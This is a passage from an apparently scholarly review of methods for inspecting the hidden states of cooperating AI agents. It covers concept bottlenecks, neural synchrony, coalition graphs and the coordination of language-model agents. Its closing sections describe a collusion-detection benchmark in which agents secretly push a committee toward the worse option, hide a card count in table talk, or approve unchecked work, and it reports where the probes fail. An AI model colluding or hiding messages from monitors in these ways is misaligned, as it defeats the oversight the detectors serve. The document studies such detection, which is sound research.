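When agents had to balance a pole on a cart, both the number of concepts and the accuracy of the estimates limited performance. On a scale from 0 to 100, agents with two concepts scored at most 38, and agents whose estimates were 85% accurate scored at most 43. Agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy scored 77. All the reinforcement-learning experiments involved a single learning agent. For teams, the same criterion could indicate which facts about a teammate would change an agent's best action. Otherwise, agents might work alone only because a concept they needed to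 coordinate was missing from the bottleneck or badly estimated.

### Memory

The policies in these experiments have no memory, so they can use a teammate's current orientation but not its past behaviour. They therefore could not have inferred a partner's skill the way the recurrent cooking agents in earlier sections did. Grupen suggests recurrent policies and histories of concepts as future work.

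Sun and colleagues have since built concepts from memory, and without labels. Each agent compresses its history into a hidden state $h$, which feeds 16 concept slots. A slot $k$ has one list of numbers for when its concept is present and another for when it is absent, and mixes the two according to a probability $p_k$:

$$c_k = p_k\,c_k^{+}(h) + (1-p_k)\,c_k^{-}(h).$$

Nobody has defined the concepts beforehand, so the researchers name them after training by measuring which slot most influences the network's reconstruction of each part of the observation. In a *StarCraft* battle between three allies and five enemies, they matched 11 slots to features such as a particular enemy or teammate. The activity of the slot labelled "enemy 1" decreased as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died, so this label seems apt.

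They then fixed one probability at a time at 0 or 1 and played ten battles with each setting. The unaltered team won every battle:

| Slot's label | Win rate with $p = 0$ | Win rate with $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent itself | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The enemy and self concepts clearly affect play, but the intervention cannot show that the agents hardly used information about their teammates. Both lists in a slot are computed from $h$, so fixing $p$ selects one of them without removing what the agent remembers. Each agent also weights its concepts using a summary of the whole team's concepts, which can carry information about teammates. With ten battles per setting, the difference between 0.90 and 1.00 is one defeat.

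Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead put the concepts in the network that combines the agents' individual value estimates into an estimate for the team. These concepts can show how training credits each agent for the team's success. However, the trained agents choose actions from their own value estimates, so changing a team-level concept after training would not directly change any agent's actions. Such a change therefore can't test whether one agent uses information about another.

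### Effects on what agents learn

Grupen compared concept bottleneck policies with ordinary ones trained by the same algorithm, which provides a check on Poupart and colleagues' worry that understandable policies perform worse. The comparison used ten policies for each of nine values of $\lambda$. For $\lambda$ up to 0.5, the bottleneck policies earned as much reward as the ordinary ones in every environment. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and from 5 upwards it was zero in all but the easiest kitchen, because the concept loss outweighed the reward. At the highest value of $\lambda$, agents in the divided kitchen made no progress on the task.

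So the bottleneck need not reduce reward, but Biswas and colleagues found that equal reward doesn't imply equal coordination. It could change how cooks coordinate, because it makes the network estimate the teammate's orientation whether or not that helps, and the policy may then use the estimate because it is available. The orientation result is good evidence about these cooks, but to extend it to cooks without a bottleneck, researchers would have to find orientation in those cooks' hidden states and patch it there.

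*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained policy unchanged and summarises a team's joint actions as a timed script. Agents following these scripts achieved 93% of the original policies' performance. The scripts describe behaviour and don't identify what any agent knows about another. But if a timed script does almost as well as the trained team, the task probably requires little information to pass between agents at run time, unless the scripted actions depend on what the agents see.

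## Comparing the hidden states of several agents

With probes and concept interventions, the researcher names a fact, such as the direction a teammate is facing, and looks for it in one agent. Researchers can also record the hidden states of several agents at once and look for what they have in common. This requires no list of concepts, so it could reveal a link between agents that nobody thought to look for.

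The main difficulty is again that hidden states can be similar because of a common cause. Neuroscience News' *Brains Sync Up When People Collaborate* describes an experiment in which all participants had similar brain activity between 45 and 180 milliseconds after a shape appeared on a screen, because they were all looking at the same pattern. Only pairs who worked together developed a lasting alignment, which was linked to rules they had agreed on. Even this later alignment need not mean that the partners were exchanging anything at that moment, since they had agreed on the rules beforehand. Artificial agents can also share inputs, prompts or training, so how much a comparison of their hidden states proves depends on how well it controls for these.

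### Shared and unique activity

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, split each individual's activity into a part that varies together with its partner's and a part that does not. They did this first for pairs of mice and then for pairs of artificial agents:

1. Record both individuals at the same moments, and rescale each neuron or network unit to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
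2. Compute the covariance of every unit in one individual with every unit in the other, which gives a matrix $C$.
3. Factorise this matrix by singular value decomposition, $C = W_X \Delta W_Y^\top$. The first columns of $W_X$ and $W_Y$ are the two directions, one in each individual, along which activity covaries most. The second columns are the next best pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The diagonal of $\Delta$ gives the strength of each pair.
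4. Shift one recording in time by a random amount, 10,000 times over. Keep a pair of directions only if its strength and its correlation both exceed 97.5% of the values from the shifted recordings.

The directions that pass make up the shared subspace, and everything at right angles to them is the unique subspace. Suppose each agent has two units, and each unit has a covariance of 0.4 with both of the partner's units. Then

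$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = 0.8 \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of an agent's two units is activity it shares with its partner. The difference between the units is unique to the agent, because it does not covary with anything in the partner.

Step 4 is necessary because a search for matching directions will find some in any two recordings. Shifting keeps each individual's rhythms and breaks only the alignment between them. This comparison does not rule out a common cause, since two mice startled by the same noise would react at the same moment.

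The mouse recordings came from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour. The shared subspace held about 30% of the variance in inhibitory neurons but only about 5% in excitatory ones. When a divider separated the mice, neither type of neuron had any shared directions. Both mice were still in the same cage, so the divider is a good control for noises and other outside events. The average activity of mice from different pairs was not correlated above chance, which rules out similarity that comes merely from going through the same kind of session.

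Neither control accounts for the encounter itself, since both mice may be in the same fight. To test whether the shared activity reflected only coordinated movement, the researchers tracked 75 features of posture and motion. In inhibitory neurons, 20% of the shared activity that behaviour could explain reflected movements by the partner that were uncorrelated with the mouse's own. This suggests that at least part of the shared subspace represented the other mouse's behaviour.

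### A chaser and an explorer

The artificial agents moved on a 10 × 10 grid. The explorer tried to visit new squares, and the chaser tried to block it by colliding with it. Each agent was a separate recurrent network with 256 units, and the two shared no weights. Each received its own position as input and could see the other agent only within the surrounding 7 × 7 squares. The researchers trained ten such pairs, and ten more pairs in a version where collisions earned no reward and the agents could not see each other.

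The chasing pairs had significantly more shared directions than the others. To test whether this came from seeing the same things, the researchers let the non-chasing agents see each other, in one version across the whole grid. Both networks then received the same two positions at every step, yet they still shared almost no directions.

So a shared input is not enough by itself. But these agents had nothing to gain from knowing each other's position and could learn to ignore it. The control doesn't cover two agents that both *use* the same input for separate purposes, like the greedy pursuers that all reacted to one evader. A better test would be a pair of chasers that each follow a third agent and cannot see each other.

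Chasing also creates shared activity because a chaser that stays close to the explorer has nearly the same position, so the two networks would covary even if each encoded only its own location. Shared position can't account for all of the shared activity, because the partner's behaviour explained some of an agent's activity even after the researchers accounted for the agent's own behaviour, and it explained more in the top shared direction than in the network as a whole. The effect was stronger in chasers than in explorers, and chasers with more partner-related activity collided with the explorer more often.

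The researchers then deleted the chaser's top ten shared directions from its hidden state before the network computed its action. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. As a control, they deleted 25 random directions that did not overlap with the ten and together held about as much variance. This caused no significant loss.

The experiment shows that the chaser uses the deleted directions, but not that it matters whether the explorer's network has matching ones. The chaser may simply use the ten directions to keep track of the explorer, and any chaser without that information would collide less. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* therefore goes too far in describing this result as direct evidence that synchronised neural patterns "causally drive social interactions".

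In the same study, trained chasers also did well against an explorer that moved at random and had no network, which supports this reading because it shows that chasing does not require shared activity. Deleting the same ten directions while the chaser pursues this random explorer would settle this. If collisions fell just as much, the loss could not come from disrupting a link between two networks.

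The random deletion is also a weaker control than it looks. To find its 25 directions, the researchers first shifted every unit in time by a different amount, which scrambled any information that several units carry together. The control therefore matches the amount of activity removed, but probably not the amount of useful information. A more informative control would delete directions that encode something else the chaser needs, such as its own position.

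### Taking the partner out of view

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, studies cooperation. Two mice on either side of a transparent, perforated divider had to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to get water. Successful pokes became rarer when the divider was opaque. The proportion of recorded neurons that tracked the partner's position also fell by 76%, compared with 23% for neurons that tracked the mouse's own position.

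The artificial version used two recurrent networks of 256 units, which had to "poke" within two time steps of each other. The ports appeared in random places, so the agents could not succeed by following a fixed schedule. Trained agents waited or backed away from the port when their partner was still far from its own, and those that waited more cooperated better. The partner's position and movement explained more of the hidden activity in agents trained to cooperate than in agents that earned rewards separately.

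The researchers tested the information channel directly by removing the partner from a trained agent's input, after which the pair made far fewer successful pokes. The same change did not affect agents that had learned to work alone, so it did not impair behavior in general. Agents trained from the start without seeing their partner learned to drink but never to cooperate, which answers the objection that the trained agents failed only because the input was unfamiliar. These results are better evidence that information passed between the agents than any correlation between their networks, even though they don't involve comparing hidden states.

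Jiang and colleagues also found units associated with holding back and with going ahead, and disrupting these units impaired cooperation. A UCLA dissertation on the same task, *Learning to work with others*, reports that silencing units for waiting affected behaviour differently from silencing units that start a movement. This suggests the two groups have different functions, although an agent might need both for any well-timed action, with or without a partner.

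### Predicting one language model from another

Language models in conversation produce one hidden state per turn instead of a continuous recording, so comparing their hidden states requires a different method. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well one model's hidden state predicts its partner's next one. Pairs of models played characters in SOTOPIA, a social simulation. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller bargain over a loveseat without knowing each other's target price.

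The researchers recorded every layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model wrote its reply. Let each row of $X$ be model A's hidden state at one turn, and the same row of $Y$ be B's hidden state when it is about to answer. Ridge regression finds the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y - XW - \mathbf{1}b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds the constants to every row. The second term discourages large weights, which tend to fit accidents in the training data. The researchers scored each fit on conversations that they had kept out of training, using

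$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the prediction}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the average}}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction worse than guessing the average value scores below 0. For each layer of A, they took the score for the layer of B that it predicted best, replaced any negative score with zero, and averaged the scores over A's layers. They then did the same using B's layers to predict A's next turn. The synchrony score is the mean of the two results.

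The researchers tested six open models from the Mistral and Llama families in all 21 possible pairs, including each model with itself, on 450 scenarios with three random seeds. Two copies of Llama-3-8B scored 0.75, two copies of Mistral-7B version 0.2 scored 0.46, and a pair with one of each scored 0.55. For these pairs, scores hardly changed when no pair of characters appeared in both the training and the test data, so the scores did not come just from memorising who was talking.

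The obvious explanation for the synchrony is that both models read the same conversation. When B is about to answer, its prompt contains nearly everything that A's did, plus A's latest message. Two controls test this explanation. The first replaces A with a passive reader that receives the same background and dialogue but no instruction to play the character or reply. The score drops substantially, and the researchers conclude that synchrony depends on engagement in the conversation.

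This control is less decisive than it seems. The hidden state at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt, not on whether anyone reads the reply, so the passive reader can differ from a participant only because its instructions differ. The hidden states of two models about to speak in character will probably resemble each other more than either resembles that of a model with no task. The drop in the score may reflect that difference, in which case synchrony would be partly explained by the participants' similar prompts.

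The second control pairs A's hidden state with B's from one or more turns later, and synchrony collapses. This rules out anything that stays the same throughout a conversation as the explanation for the synchrony, such as the characters, the setting or a general resemblance between the models. But one turn later, B has read two messages that were not in the conversation when A's state was recorded, so we would expect the prediction to get worse even if it relied only on the text the models share.

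The collapse may also look sharper than it is. Each regression had about 5,200 training examples, and most of these models have 4,096 numbers in each layer, so the regression could easily fit noise. Many control fits scored below zero, which the researchers interpret as no synchrony, but a negative score shows only that the fit failed on new data. A weak link could still exist.

A cleaner experiment would keep both prompts in their usual form and change only the message. A researcher could record A's hidden state, have A write several different replies to the same prompt, and show B one of them. A starts from the same hidden state each time, so any change in B must come from the words it received. If B's state hardly changed, the shared history would account for most of the synchrony.

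### Synchrony and social performance

Pairs with higher synchrony also did better in the simulation, according to another language model that rated how well the characters met their goals, kept their secrets and so on. Newer models scored higher on both measures, so the researchers checked whether general ability could explain the link. They held fixed the models' scores on a test of instruction-following and then on a test of reasoning over long texts:

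| Model pairs | Number of pairs | Correlation with performance | With instruction-following fixed | With long-text reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Both Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The paper describes the correlations that remain as positive and significant. All are positive, but with six pairs and one variable held fixed, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and those for Llama (0.27) and Mistral (0.81) do not. The six pairs in each family also come from only three models, so they are not independent. Instruction-following could account for much of the link, since a model that follows its instructions closely will both play its character well and process the prompt more predictably.

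Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that only experiments with interventions could show whether synchrony affects performance. In a further test, they had each model state its emotion before every turn and hid these statements from the other model. Each model's hidden state still predicted the other's stated emotion better than chance, for both the previous and the next turn. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the other model, though it could have come directly from the tone of the messages.

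### Finding groups by cutting a graph

To identify groups among more than two agents, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of every pair of agents, then look for the division across which it is lowest. They define a coalition as a set of agents whose hidden states depend more on one another than on those of the other agents, so the term does not imply agreement or intention.

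Suppose there are four agents. Agents 1 and 2 share 1.0 bits, as do agents 3 and 4, and every other pair shares 0.1:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 1.0 & 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0 & 1.0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1.0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing the group into sets $A$ and $B$ cuts the links between them. If we simply chose the division that cuts the least, we might often split off one agent that has weak links to everybody. The normalised cut avoids this by comparing what is cut with the total strength of each side's links:

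$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}.$$

Here $\text{vol}(A)$ adds up all the links of each agent in $A$. Every agent in the example has links worth $1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$, so a pair has a volume of 2.4. There are three kinds of division:

| Division | Information cut | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 / 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
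| 1 / 2, 3 and 4 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 3 / 2 and 4 | 2.2 | 1.83 |

The first division is clearly best. The six links total 2.4 bits, of which $0.4/2.4$, or about 17%, crosses the cut. If all six links were equally strong, a division into two pairs would cut four of them, or 67% of the total.

The number of possible divisions roughly doubles with each extra agent, so Berg and colleagues use a shortcut. They put the agents' total links on the diagonal of a matrix $D$ and compute

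$$L = I - D^{-1/2} M D^{-1/2}.$$

The Fiedler vector, the eigenvector of $L$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue, gives each agent a number whose sign determines the agent's side. In the example, this vector is proportional to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which puts agents 1 and 2 on one side and agents 3 and 4 on the other. Repeating the procedure on each side can reveal smaller groups. Because the graph contains only pairwise links, it can miss synergy, as other pairwise measures do.

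### Twelve agents in three groups

Berg and colleagues tested the method on twelve small networks, divided into three groups of two pairs. Each agent's input was its identity, a target given to everyone in its group and another given only to its pair. Agents received more reward for choosing the same action as the rest of their group, and a bonus for matching their partner.

After 20,000 training episodes, the first cut separated one whole group from the other two in four of five runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. In another experiment, agents 2 and 4 swapped groups partway through training. The average reward dipped briefly and recovered, while the mutual information showed both agents' new groups in all five runs.

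The swap is evidence that hidden states can reveal a reorganisation that the average reward does not. Berg and colleagues make the broader claim that hidden states can reveal one when behaviour gives no sign of it, but a record of which agents chose the same action would have shown agent 2 matching its new group.

A more basic problem is that these agents could not observe one another or exchange messages. Once trained, members of a group were connected only by the target each received as input. The method correctly identified which agents had received the same target, but it would probably find similar groups among untrained networks given the same inputs. Moving an agent to another group presumably changed its target too, so its hidden states would have started to match those of its new group before it had learned anything.

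The researchers do address shared input in a separate test for false positives. They trained twelve agents independently, each to imitate a fixed program assigned to its group, and agents in the same group then chose the same action 98.4% of the time when given the same input. They compared the agents in three ways:

| Compared | Inputs during the test | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The same for all agents | All three |
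| Hidden states | Different for each agent | None |
| Hidden states | The same for all agents | Clear groups |

With different inputs, average mutual information within the two sides of the best cut was only 1.01 times the average between them. Berg and colleagues conclude that clustering by behaviour gives a false alarm and their method does not. However, the first two rows differ in both their inputs and what the researchers compared. When the inputs were the same, comparing hidden states gave the same false alarm as comparing actions.

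The result in the second row was also inevitable. If separate networks receive independent random inputs and have no contact, their hidden states are independent, however the networks were trained. The same would be true of the twelve agents with group rewards if each received its own random target. This control prevents shared input from creating an apparent coalition, but here it would also hide the groups that the first experiment was meant to detect.

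### Four names in one prompt

Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The "agents" were four names, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, in a single prompt. The researchers recorded the hidden state at each name in layer 14 of 28 and estimated mutual information over 200 versions of each kind of prompt, with the names randomly reassigned to different roles. They repeated this with five sets of prompts:

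| What the prompt described | Division found | Mutual information within sides, relative to across |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | The teams, in 5 of 5 sets | 1.09 |
| One team of four | No consistent division | 1.00 |
| Two pairs working together, no team names | The pairs, in 5 of 5 | 1.08 |
| Team names that contradict who works together | The named teams, in 5 of 5 | 1.15 |
| One pair working together, two people alone, no team names | The pair and the other two, in 5 of 5 | 1.19 |

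When the prompt described people changing teams, the division followed the new teams in all five sets. The method has an advantage over a single score because the division showed that the groups were different, which the total mutual information could not have done, as it was similar in the last two rows (3.49 and 3.81).

The ratios are small compared with the ratio of 10 in the four-agent example, perhaps partly because the estimation method sorts each unit's activity into eight bins. With 200 prompts, this method would estimate roughly 0.12 nats of mutual information by chance, even between two unrelated units. Adding the same amount to every link moves the ratio closer to one.

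Shared input is an even greater concern here, because all four hidden states come from one model reading one text. The example prompts name teammates in the same sentence, as in "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob." The researchers varied which team came first, but teammates' names still appeared side by side. Prompts that mention teammates in separate sentences would help show whether the hidden states reflect team membership or just how close the names are in the text.

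Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show the kind of coalition that separate agents might form. They recommend using the method to flag groups for closer study and suggest trying it on language-model agents that exchange messages. For a clear test, members of a group would need to receive independent inputs and have no contact except through those messages, so that any dependence between their hidden states would have to come from the messages.

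## Teams of language-model agents: text, shared records and passed hidden states

Teams of language-model agents usually run on one pretrained model and have seldom trained together, so any convention between them must come from pretraining, their prompts or the conversation itself. They exchange readable text, which is easy to inspect, but reading a message doesn't show whether it affected the agent that received it. Agents can also leave notes in a shared record for others to read later. In some systems, one agent passes its hidden state to another without converting it to text.

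Two copies of the same model will often answer a question alike without any exchange, so the shared model is a common cause that is hard to remove. This similarity helps when a task requires agents to agree, but hinders them when they need to do different things.

### Guessing a sum without talking

Riedl (2025) studied a task of the second kind in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low, which is at most one bit of information.

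The obvious strategy is binary search, in which an agent always guesses the middle of the remaining range. If all ten agents do this, they make the same guess, so the sum is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 237, the closest sums they can reach are 230 and 240. They could succeed if three guessed 23 and seven guessed 24, but no agent is told which group it belongs to.

In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. Randomness presumably helps by keeping identical agents from all making the same move at once.

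Riedl then ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first explained only the game and the binary-search strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. No group received this instruction without personas, so the experiment can't separate the instruction's effect from that of the combination.

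### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

To look for coordination in the guesses, Riedl used partial information decomposition. This splits what two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ tell us about a target $T$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;T) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S.$$

The redundancy $R$ is information that either source provides alone, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique to one source, and the synergy $S$ is available only from both together. Three simple cases, in which every source is a fair coin toss, show the difference:

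| How the target is set | Bits from $X_1$ alone | Bits from $X_2$ alone | Bits from both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, and $T$ copies them | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| $T$ copies $X_1$, and $X_2$ is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to $X_1$ |
| $T$ is 1 exactly when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

The last case is the exclusive-or function. It works like the earlier example of synergy, in which an agent goes forward only if two others moved the same way.

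In more complicated cases, the parts are harder to separate. We also know that $I(X_1;T) = U_1 + R$ and $I(X_2;T) = U_2 + R$, but this gives only three equations for four unknowns, so a researcher has to choose a definition of redundancy. Riedl's main definition is the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide about each value of the target, averaged over those values.

Riedl's first time-delayed test takes two agents' guesses in one round as the sources and their guesses in the next round as the target. It labels each guess high or low relative to an equal share of the hidden number, computes the synergy for every pair of agents, and takes the median.

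This test can report synergy between independent agents. Suppose A and B each start high or low at random and then repeat their own choice. Their present guesses give two bits about their next guesses, one from each agent, and both bits should count as unique. But each agent supplies one bit about every possible outcome, and the definition counts the smaller of the two agents' amounts as redundancy. The result is one bit of redundancy, no unique information and one bit of synergy. The alternative definition that Riedl used as a check gives the same result.

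The second test asks whether the group's total error $V$ predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses $X_k$ do:

$$S_{\text{group}} = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

Riedl treats a positive score as a sign of emergence. If ten agents swing between high and low in perfect step, the score is $1 - 10 = -9$ bits, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. A positive score is harder to interpret because it can arise even if every agent responds only to the feedback. The error in one round determines the feedback, which shifts everyone's next guess, and those guesses determine the next error. The current total can therefore predict the next one better than its parts do.

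### Shuffled guesses

Positive scores can arise without coordination, so Riedl compared them with scores from guesses shuffled in two ways. The guesses can be arranged in a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. Shuffling within rows keeps every round's total but mixes up which agent made which guess, which removes any effect of stable roles. Shuffling along the columns is meant to break the timing between agents while keeping each agent's own habits.

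In the detailed procedure, the column shuffle moves blocks of two rounds for all agents together. This breaks about half of the links between successive rounds, including those between an agent's own guesses. Two unconnected agents could therefore still beat the baseline if each tended to guess high for several rounds and then low for several. Riedl also removed each agent's linear trend, but that would not remove this pattern.

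A stricter control subtracts the guesses that simple binary-search programs would have made. With guesses sorted into three levels instead of two, the choice of control reverses the result. The table gives the probability of synergy at least this far above the shuffled baseline arising by chance:

| What Riedl removed first | Plain prompt | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
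| Each agent's linear trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Binary-search behaviour | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl argues that the second row isolates real coordination because it removes what agents would do if each only followed the feedback. That is a sensible reason to prefer it, but a single value of 0.025 among three conditions is weak evidence, particularly when another reasonable control gives 0.991.

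The group-error test has a similar weakness. Its scores were above the baseline under all three prompts, most clearly with the plain one. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the finding depends on small differences pooled over hundreds of groups.

### What personas and thinking about others changed

The evidence that the prompts made agents differ from one another is stronger. Riedl fitted statistical models to each group's guesses and checked whether the models fit better when each agent had its own average and trend. The fit improved in more groups with personas than without, and in still more when agents also had to think about the others. Some agents wrote about the others before guessing, and one rounded its number down in case others rounded up.

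A further test measured how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error. The guesses beat the shuffled baseline only with the third prompt. Adding the third agent to the best pair improved the prediction by essentially nothing, which Riedl takes as a sign of alignment between agents rather than a more complex three-way dependence.

The GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often under all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with both did better. Riedl estimated that the third prompt improved performance slightly by raising synergy, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded more often with personas than with the plain prompt. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

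Very little information passes between agents in this game, and the group feedback is the only run-time channel. The experimenter supplied the personas and, with the third prompt, the idea of complementary roles. The agents turned these differences into different guesses.

### Passing hidden states

A language model normally turns its hidden state into text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it chooses among 128,000 tokens, each can carry at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. The appeal of latent multi-agent systems, in which agents pass each other hidden states instead of text, is that an agent could in principle share much more of what it has computed.

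*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined the hidden states in a team of four such agents working on mathematics, multiple-choice science questions and programming. Linear probes identified the task and the agent's role almost perfectly. But most of the available space was effectively unused, and the agents' states were highly redundant with one another.

The task and the role can be read from a channel that carries little information. Distinguishing four roles takes two bits, and distinguishing three kinds of task takes about 1.6. The system's designers also assign each agent its role, so a probe that reads the role may only be reading the agent's instructions. We would expect the redundancy from copies of one model working on the same problem.

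The hidden states also indicated whether the answer would be correct, most clearly in the middle layers. This signal was equally strong in a single agent working alone. According to the analysis, the apparent richness of the hidden states therefore comes from the underlying model rather than from learned coordination.

The single-agent comparison supports this conclusion for correctness, because an agent without partners cannot have received the signal from one. The passed states could still be useful, since a sender could pass on one decisive fact in a small part of its state while the rest duplicated what the receiver already knew. To show rich exchange, researchers would have to find information in the passed state that the receiver lacked and that changed its answer. They could give one number from a maths problem only to the sender, then swap in the state the sender produces when that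 number is different. If the receiver's answer changed to match, the hidden state must have carried the number.

### Combining probes to detect collusion

Colluding agents may keep their plans out of text that others can read. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, therefore ran a probe on every agent in a team and combined the results. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three tiers.

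The first, Core, has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Each scenario has an honest version and a collusion version. In the collusion version, two members have secret instructions to push for the worse option and can confer privately first. The researchers kept 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. They trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest members and used its output as each agent's score.

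They combined the agents in five ways:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the team |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier given the scores' variance, range and mean, and the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier given all four hidden states, ordered by score |
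| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between pairs of hidden states |

Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Peak Suspicion gives 2.0, and Deception Split gives $1.8 - 0 = 1.8$. If an honest team in an unfamiliar task instead scores 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9 because the task raises everybody's score, Peak Suspicion is still 2.0, but Deception Split falls to 0.1. But Deception Split has the drawback of assuming exactly two colluders. Rose and colleagues argue that no single rule is likely to be best in general, because the right one depends on how many agents collude and how strongly collusion affects each score.

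Of the five methods, only Activation Alignment directly compares one agent with another, as the synchrony scores and coalition graphs of the previous section do. The others mainly check whether each agent seems suspicious on its own.

The other two tiers test whether a detector trained on committees works elsewhere. Transfer has six kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing, with 36 honest and 36 collusion runs. In Stego, one blackjack player counts cards and uses a privately agreed code to hide the count in table talk, so that a partner knows how much to bet. Language models that read the Stego transcripts could not identify the colluding teams unless they had seen examples of such codes.

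Rose and colleagues rate each detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance. On Core, all four models reached 1.00 with most methods. On the other tiers the results varied more, with Transfer first and Stego second in each cell:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
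| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

Some complete failures don't show up in the averages. On a research-report task, Peak Suspicion scored 0.12 with GPT-OSS-20B, so it usually ranked the honest team as more suspicious. This model's Transfer scores cover only three of the six tasks, because its agents refused to collude or failed the researchers' checks in the others. When two of eight Qwen agents colluded, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 on Transfer but stayed almost perfect on Stego.

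A practical alarm must also rarely go off for honest teams. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B detected 38% of the collusion runs in Transfer. This figure is a rough estimate because, with only 36 honest runs, a 1% limit allows no false alarms.

The probes did worst when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe performed at chance, while Sorted Concatenation reached 0.73. Rose and colleagues caution that some of these approvals may have reflected poor judgement rather than collusion.

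### The instruction or the decision

In NARCBench's own tasks, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. To try to keep the probe from relying on this difference, Rose and colleagues varied the wording and gave all four agents the same final request. But the secret instruction was still in the colluders' prompts, and a language model's hidden state at the end of a text can reflect anything earlier in it. They also trained a probe to tell two random groups of honest agents apart, and it could not. Because neither group had a secret instruction, this check could not show whether the original probe relied on one.

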